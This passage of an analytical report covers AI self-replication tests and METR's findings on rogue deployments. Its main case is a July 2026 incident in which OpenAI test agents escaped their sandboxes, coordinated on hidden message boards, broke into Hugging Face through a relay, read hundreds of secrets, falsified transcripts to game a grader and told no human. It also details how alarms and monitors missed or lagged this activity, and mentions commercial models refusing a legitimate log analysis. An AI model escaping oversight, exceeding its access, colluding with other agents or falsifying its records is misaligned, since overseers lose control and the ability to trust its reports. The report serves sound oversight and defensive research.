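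Scores for separate parts overstate how often a model would complete the whole task. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of success at each of the four stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. AISI designed the benchmark mainly to support the inference that a model that can't do the parts probably can't do the whole task.

### Tests of the whole sequence

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reports tests in which agents attempted several stages in a row. The researchers, from the non-profit Palisade Research, instructed each agent to break into a second machine and set up a working model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

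The open models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models can't reach their own weight files, so they copied those of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The paper's success rates exclude the many runs that ended in a refusal. The last column shows the rates with those runs included.

| Model | Weights copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Stand-in | 6% | 6% |
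| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Stand-in | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Stand-in | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Stand-in | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Stand-in | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Stand-in | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

The success rate excluding refusals better measures ability, while the rate including them is closer to what someone would get from an unmodified model. Both rates are imprecise. For example, Opus 4.6 made 36 attempts that did not end in refusal, so its true success rate on such attempts could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%.

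The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the second step succeeded in 9% of runs and the third in 6%. If those rates applied one after another, about one attempt in 1,000 would complete all three steps. In a separate demonstration, though, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed three steps from a single instruction, without human help. It spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

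These seem to be the most recent public results for the full sequence. They cover models released up to March 2026, and developers have released more capable ones since. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reported that the abilities AI research draws on were also getting harder to measure. Opus 4.6 installed a working copy of a mid-sized model on a poorly secured machine in most attempts, and it is reasonable to assume that the best models of late 2026 can do at least as much. No published test shows a model doing this unnoticed with a frontier model's weights.

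Newer data may be scarce partly because developers no longer treat self-replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally made it a trigger in its Responsible Scaling Policy, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases.

### What a successful test leaves out

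Nobody tried to stop the agents in the Palisade tests. Each target had one easy flaw and no other defenses, and there was no limit on how much data the agents could send. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes an outside expert, O'Reilly, who pointed out that the researchers had planted the flaws. O'Reilly also said that malware had copied itself between machines for decades, but knew of no case of anyone doing this with a language model in the wild.

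The models' small size matters at least as much. At two bytes per weight, Qwen3.6-27B takes up about 54 gigabytes and runs on a single chip. A two-terabyte frontier model is 37 times as large and might need 16 chips. At an egress limit of 10 megabits per second, even the small model would take 12 hours to send out, and the large one 18.5 days. The test in effect skipped this transfer stage, when a developer has the best chance of noticing the copying.

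In a minority of the successful runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the stand-in model from Hugging Face because it was publicly available there. This was a sensible way to complete the task, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have taken secret weights out of a guarded network.

RepliBench used simulated versions of payment services and cloud companies where possible. A simulation can test whether an agent fills in a form correctly, but not whether a real company's fraud department would catch the new account by comparing it with others opened that week. AISI says that success on its tasks doesn't guarantee success on the real equivalents, and that a real agent would have to complete several steps in sequence "while remaining undetected".

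Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a security team detects and stops 90% of attempts, whether or not they would otherwise have worked. An agent with Opus 4.6's success rate of 81% would then get a copy running in about 8% of attempts. If it attacked 30 separate companies with equally good teams, it would have about a 92% chance of at least one success, but at least one team would almost certainly detect it. Detecting such an agent is therefore much easier than finding every copy it has made, which depends on the companies that detected it telling those that did not.

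The tests also provide little evidence about whether an agent would try to copy itself without being told to. Palisade told its agents to make copies. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had seen no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite two earlier studies that put models under pressure. In one, more than half of the models attempted to replicate, and in the other, some models tried to copy their weights to an outside server when told that they would be replaced. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a newer scenario of this kind, in which an automated process keeps scaling down the services an agent has deployed. The results under pressure don't contradict AISI's report, because "spontaneously" excludes the situations that those studies set up. A provider should probably care more about the pressured cases, since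 agents in real use often have goals that a shutdown would interrupt.

### Why a failed test goes out of date

GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 of its attempts. This is fairly strong evidence that the model rarely succeeds in that setup, because a true success rate above about 3.5% would have produced at least one success 95% of the time. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released four months later, succeeded in a third of its attempts. The Claude models' success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. The 2025 results therefore stopped being a good reason to relax monitoring in less than a year.

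The improvement can be abrupt because success requires every step to work. The GPT models that never produced a working copy still broke into the target at high rates. A model that can do all but one of the steps scores zero overall, and a modest gain on the missing step can raise that score a great deal. Scores for each step, which both RepliBench and the Palisade paper report, give earlier warning than the overall rate.

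A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can do this when told to. In more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests, it found no models reasoning about deliberately underperforming, though a few noticed they were being tested and changed their behavior. The search would have missed a model that didn't write such reasoning down.

### How hard independent copies would be to shut down

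In 2024, METR published an analysis of "rogue replication", in which agents outside human control acquire money and computing power, make more copies of themselves, and avoid shutdown. According to an AI-generated summary, PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, the researchers concluded that such agents could earn significant revenue from crimes such as scams and obtain substantial numbers of AI chips through illegitimate channels. They thought it would probably be impractical for the authorities to shut down hidden groups of copies. METR nonetheless gave lower priority to a test threshold specific to this threat, preferring to measure general autonomy and the ability to adapt.

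In an online debate about such agents, one participant argued that they would become easier to detect as they made more copies and did more work. This participant thought it would be hard to prevent the crimes but relatively easy to stop the agents from spending the proceeds on computing. Another agreed that limiting the scale of such operations was possible, but expected that shutting down every one would be quite tough.

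The cost of computing supports the reply, at least for frontier models. At \$3 per chip-hour, a thousand copies on 16 chips each would cost about \$420 million a year. Very few customers rent on that scale, and a provider would normally know them well. But a model small enough for one chip would cost \$72 a day, which could pass for a student's project. The reply is therefore more convincing for a large population of highly capable copies than for a few weak ones. A few capable copies that stayed small would fall between these cases, and may be the hardest case because they could wait.

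METR returned to the question with much better access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models and told it how they monitored them. METR studied "rogue deployments", which are groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Such a group could run inside the developer's own data center, where an egress limit would not detect it because no weights would leave. METR concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust.

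Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes a more specific version of this conclusion, that the agents could not have hidden a deployment "of significant scale" from an active investigation by the company or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This does not cover what happens before an investigation starts. The conclusion also may not hold for long, since METR (2026) wrote in a June progress report that more robust deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

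The participating companies could redact non-public information or drop out of the exercise without public notice. METR acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider central. These conditions make METR's conclusions more likely to be too mild than too alarming, though METR stands by them.

### METR's October 2026 review

In its August 2026 *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. It then makes claims about the models' motives and the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary, notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from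 "very low" to "low".

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they believed its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

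The review was relatively lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that the process changed none of METR's conclusions. The criticism of the monitoring deserves particular weight because a company with a veto has little reason to let unfair criticism through.

METR had reached a slightly more reassuring conclusion in March about Claude Opus 4.6, the model that did best in the Palisade tests. METR (2026) judged the risk very low but not negligible, though it worried that the model might behave better when it recognized a test. METR said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use with no major incident. No such evidence exists for a model that a company has so far used only internally.

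If limited ability is what keeps the risk low, the risk will rise as models improve unless something else compensates. Let $a$ be the chance that a model attempts to copy itself out, $c$ the chance that it is able to, and $m$ the chance that monitoring misses the attempt until it is too late. The overall chance is roughly

$$a \times c \times m.$$

If $c$ rose from 2% to 60% over a few model generations (the figures are invented), the risk would be 30 times higher. A monitoring system that previously missed half of all attempts would have to miss fewer than 2% to keep the risk unchanged. This would be even harder in practice because a model that is better at copying itself is probably also better at hiding, so $m$ tends to rise with $c$.

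For now, agents appear to be worse at hiding their activity than at copying themselves. Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their written reasoning and in logs. Rein cites an OpenAI case in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. A monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person was reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for another two and a half hours, which would have been long enough to send out a one-terabyte model at 1 gigabit per second. Better detection would have made little difference, because nearly all the delay came after the alarm.

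Searching old records is slower and can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, missed a set in which the model had internet access, so an incident from January 2026 was not discovered until August. A second search, of 481 million transcripts, found no other cases as serious.

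Rein's main recommendation is to treat an agent's transcripts and other outputs as untrusted input, and to protect the systems that record and display them as critical security infrastructure. A compute provider can add its flow records and its billing records for the agent's chips, which the developer can't easily produce alone. An agent writes its own transcript as it works, but it would have to break into the provider as well to alter these records.

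## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. According to the public reports, they were looking for a way to pass a test, not trying to copy model weights. The case is still relevant to weight theft because capable agents moved data through several companies' systems for days. Those companies have since described which alarms went off and when, and how their staff responded.

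### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, but the sandboxes could reach a shared server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in that server. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

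Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents soon worked out the flags by other means, but believed that a grader would read their records and reject any answer obtained that way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader never checked how answers were obtained, so the break-in couldn't have improved the agents' scores.

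### Whether they reached any weights

OpenAI's technical report doesn't say whether the agents could have reached model weights. Their access inside OpenAI was probably greatest on July 19, when they gained administrator rights over a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes passwords and keys. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of these secrets gave access to the storage that held its models. It reports no effect on customer data or its products, but that doesn't show whether the agents could have reached the weights.

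The independent investigation by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research can't settle it either. OpenAI set the period they examined, which ended on July 13, six days before the agents took over the cluster.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. It did not mention anyone copying private models. The agents' stated reasons also suggest they were after something other than weights. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour for new arrivals. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and none of the categories concerned weights.

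The incident is therefore poor evidence about whether agents would steal weights or how hard that would be for them, but much better evidence about how quickly companies notice agents where they shouldn't be.

### The alarms, in order

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet | A team inside OpenAI | OpenAI reports no response |
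| June 27 | A port sweep in the research network | OpenAI's on-call responders | Traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| July 4–5 | The package server failed, then an alert | OpenAI's incident responders | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and allowed tests to resume on July 7 |
| By July 13 | Related anomalies in security records | Hugging Face | Cut the agents off, contacted Modal and disclosed the intrusion on July 16 |
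| July 19 | Unusual identity-related calls | OpenAI's security staff | Investigated, and began stopping the test after five and a half hours |
| July 20 | Matching credentials and a shared outside account | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Connected the two investigations; OpenAI went public on July 21 |

A port sweep checks many machines to see which services respond, and intruders often run one soon after they get in. On June 27 the responders correctly identified the sweep's source. They also found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other machines, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. The alerts were probably hard to judge because a hacking test is expected to produce them, which gave the staff an obvious harmless explanation for activity that would be alarming elsewhere.

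By July 5, the responders had more evidence. The agents had used the package server so heavily that it failed, and the investigation found an unauthorized account and other signs that someone had gained administrator access. OpenAI removed the shared password that the agents had been using, blocked the flaw it had found and reported it to the server's developer. The rebuild also erased the message board. But agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, and they had a new message board by that evening.

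OpenAI had treated the problem as a flaw in a server, but the agents' behavior was at least as important. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the leaders of the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Two groups of employees had already seen it, one in May and one on June 27, so better sensors would not have fixed this. A shared record of past alerts might have, if the July responders had been required to search it before restarting the tests.

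Another possible signal came on July 9, when OpenAI's network controls refused an agent's attempt to reach the internet. The agent then found another way to reach it. OpenAI doesn't mention the refusal triggering an alert. In an environment that is supposed to have no internet access, refused connections should be rare enough to investigate, although a program checking for updates could also cause one.

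OpenAI reports no further alert until July 19, more than 11 days after the agents regained internet access. That would have been long enough to send out a one-terabyte model even at 10 megabits per second.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion about six days before OpenAI's July 19 alert. Its monitoring system uses a language model to separate real warnings from the daily noise in security records. The system flagged the break-in because several signals together pointed to one, although no single record revealed the agents.

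The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server on Saturday, July 11. In under 13 hours they had administrator-level access in several of the company's clusters. Hugging Face shut them out on Monday, July 13, after they had copied private data and source code. The attack was already winding down by then, because many of the agents had stopped at about 01:30 UTC on July 12 for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Detection limited the damage but came too late to prevent it. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

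Hugging Face also used AI to investigate the attack. Its analysis agents reconstructed the sequence from a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. A compute provider investigating a suspected theft of weights could run into the same refusals, so it would be wise to have a suitable model tested and ready beforehand.

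### From the July 19 alert to the link

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19. The calls it flagged came from the package server's roles (sets of permissions). Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

Much of the most serious activity inside OpenAI happened between those two times. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, took full control of an underlying machine at 15:59, and created an administrator account at 16:48. An intruder with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could have sent out about 2.5 terabytes during the same five and a half hours. The alarm worked, but it would have come too late to prevent the theft of model weights that had no other protection.

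The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI doesn't describe the agents using these credentials, and the agents read them more than two and a half hours after the alert, too late to use them to suppress it. Depending on what they allow, such credentials might let an intruder interfere with the alarms. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping its monitoring credentials in a separate store that no research machine can reach, and by sending a copy of the alerts to an outside party.

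When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, it did not yet know that its own agents had carried out the attack. It was asking, as a customer, whether the intrusion had exposed its data. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack. It had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

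OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found that server name. If it was already in the records on July 17, the two companies might have found the connection before the agents took over OpenAI's cluster by sharing more information that day. Companies are understandably cautious about sharing details of an open investigation, but a list of server names, accounts and addresses seen in an attack reveals little about customers and is quick to check.

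Disclosure can also help other companies find incidents they have missed, as OpenAI's disclosure did for Anthropic. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also reportedly set up improvised message boards.

### The relay on Modal

On July 9 the agents took control of a container at the cloud company Modal. Modal says the container belonged to a customer whose application was designed to run anyone's code and was open to the internet without a login. In Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Akshat Bubna of Modal attributes the breach to a flaw in the customer's code. OpenAI agrees that the agents did not break into Modal's platform, and Modal says no other customer's work was affected.

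The agents used the container as a relay and a base for the attack on Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), it was apparently one of several systems they passed through. OpenAI (2026) said in a July 28 update that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services. They used one account as a relay and staging point and another for storage, and only read data in the other two.

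Relaying traffic divides the evidence between companies. OpenAI's records could show traffic leaving its package server for an outside service. Modal's could show a customer's container connecting to Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's could show a visitor from Modal. Each connection might look ordinary to the company that recorded it. Before the agents used the relay to reach Hugging Face, it had turned some of them away as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server, according to Wijk and colleagues. Those requests were an early clue to where the attack came from.

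Wijk and colleagues report that Hugging Face contacted Modal on July 13 to get the agents locked out, which suggests that Modal had not yet acted on its own. The activity was hard for a provider to catch because the container was built to run strangers' code, so unfamiliar programs in it were normal. The account also belonged to a genuine customer, so a stricter identity check would have found nothing wrong.

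Looking for exposed applications before anyone misuses them is more promising. A provider can test which of its customers' applications accept commands from the internet without a login, and ask the owners whether they intended that. Modal says this setting is never the default. A customer who chose it deliberately could say so in one reply, so false alarms would be easy to resolve.

### Sixteen megabytes, 731 megabytes and two terabytes

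OpenAI gives the sizes of two private files that the agents copied from Hugging Face. Both came from CyberGym, a test similar to ExploitGym. The agents uploaded the first in encrypted pieces to a public page. They downloaded the second to the container on Modal and later to OpenAI's research environment.

| File | Size | Share of a two-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| First CyberGym file | 16 MB | 0.0008% |
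| Second CyberGym file | 731 MB | 0.04% |

Neither file would have triggered an alarm set to catch terabyte-scale transfers, or many alarms with lower thresholds. Copying a two-terabyte model would take more than 2,700 transfers the size of the larger file. Even at 10 megabits per second, that file takes less than ten minutes to send. Hugging Face is designed for downloading large files, and a research environment that regularly installs software could easily receive several hundred megabytes on an ordinary day.

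None of the alerts that OpenAI describes came from the amount of data transferred. The incident doesn't show whether volume alarms work against agents, because these agents never tried to move anything large enough to test one. It does show that a volume alarm can't replace general intrusion detection, since the agents took credentials, source code and test data without needing to send much. The credentials were probably the most damaging loss. An intruder might take all of these before touching the weights, so a developer that relied on volume alone could miss the whole preparation for a theft.

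Counting events would have detected this activity better than counting bytes. The relevant part of the rebuilt package server held about 20 million files and folders when OpenAI copied it on July 20. Wijk and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5% of the entries outside the message board looked like ordinary use. The board contained about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files that agents had shared. If each fragment held around 200 characters, they would total a few hundred megabytes. A byte counter might not have flagged that amount as unusual, but a limit on how many new entries one sandbox could create would have flagged the activity.

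### More than a thousand agents, and some false records

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Some assigned work to others, and some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the group. Stopping one such agent therefore does not stop the attack, since the others may already have its credentials and notes.

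None of the agents reported the attack to a human, though many acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. The investigators found at most six that considered telling a human.

Some agents also developed a way to falsify their own transcripts, making them show one command while the computer ran another, or show false output. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained clear evidence of this. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, such as making a command that should have returned one word return another. The tampering was aimed at the automatic grader, and there was very little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. The investigators found no agent that had managed to rewrite an earlier part of its transcript.

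OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with the independent findings, since the false output appeared in transcripts that OpenAI had handed over. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI was describing other attempts. OpenAI doesn't explain this, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen its report when they published theirs. The independent account is more convincing on whether agents altered some transcripts, because it gives a count and specific examples.

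The false output supports Rein's advice to treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted. Most of the evidence connecting OpenAI to the attack came from other sources, such as credentials in a storage account and a server name in Hugging Face's records.

### Limits of the investigation

Three people spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They couldn't collect data directly from OpenAI's systems or question the research model. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

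More access changed the findings considerably. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They discovered the false output only on the third visit, when OpenAI gave them a much fuller set. To check this set, they picked 100 messages at random and traced all but one to their sources. They estimate that the final data cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

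The transcripts were far too long for the investigators to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes and sometimes uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. The investigators didn't notice it lying, but weren't confident that they would have. The overall account seems reliable, because the messages exist and OpenAI and Hugging Face describe the same events. The count of 96 is less certain and probably too low, because the classifier missed some tampering that the investigators found in other ways.

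### What OpenAI changed

By July 23 OpenAI had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family and had locked down the weights. It later moved the affected versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began rekeying them, which normally means encrypting them again with new keys. This is a sensible precaution after intruders have read hundreds of secrets, because any old key among those secrets would not decrypt the new copies.

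OpenAI may have taken these steps mainly to keep its own researchers from running a model that had just attacked another company, so they don't show that it thought the weights had leaked. On July 29, six days after the lockdown, OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same family. Finding every copy evidently took time even during an emergency, which supports RAND's advice to gather copies in a few monitored places beforehand.

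OpenAI's other changes cover the network, detection and shutdown:

- **Outgoing connections.** Research clusters can reach only a short list of approved destinations. High-risk work gets no internet access, direct or indirect, apart from a controlled service that supplies stored web pages. Separate controls are meant to stop a compromised machine from changing its own network limits.
- **Detection.** OpenAI is placing several independent detectors on approved connections, including ones for unusual volumes and for data leaving without permission. It is also adding sensors to individual machines, decoys and automatic tests of whether the controls still work.
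- **Shutdown.** OpenAI is building tools that can stop every run of a given test or type of agent across the company.

The network changes address the most direct cause, because the agents escaped through a service that OpenAI had approved. Using several detectors adds little protection over using one if they can all fail together, for example if one stolen administrator account can switch them all off. OpenAI has not published results showing how well the new controls work, and in August it described several of them as still in development.

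Faster shutdown may be the most valuable change. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity in an agent's reasoning or actions. If the notified teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. A similar rule for the July 19 alert would have paused the test by about 13:00, before the agents read the secrets at 14:43. Pausing by default would probably also have stopped the run on June 27, when the responders knew the activity was real and decided it could continue.

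### Would reasoning monitors have caught it?

OpenAI also claims that its current monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning, would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". It doesn't give a detection rate or a false alarm rate, or say which message would have triggered the page.

Monitoring could plausibly have caught the agents in time. They regained internet access about three days before they first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server, and they wrote openly about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues looked for evidence that agents were trying to disguise their reasoning to fool the grader and found none. OpenAI also ran preliminary tests of a different safeguard, which reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, and found that this safeguard would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

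OpenAI says it used "the hindsight of our investigation" to make its monitor better at finding this kind of behavior. A detector adjusted to one incident will do well on that incident but may do worse on the next. A fairer test would use runs that the monitor's designers had never seen, including ordinary hacking tests in which the agents stayed within the rules.

False alarms are a particular concern in hacking tests, because agents are supposed to reason about breaking into systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If it had launched 20,000 and the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, staff would have received 20 false alarms. They could probably investigate that many, but a rate of 2% would produce 400.

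Paging staff earlier would also have helped only if they had acted on the alert. OpenAI's staff received a real warning on June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, understood where it came from, and let the test continue.
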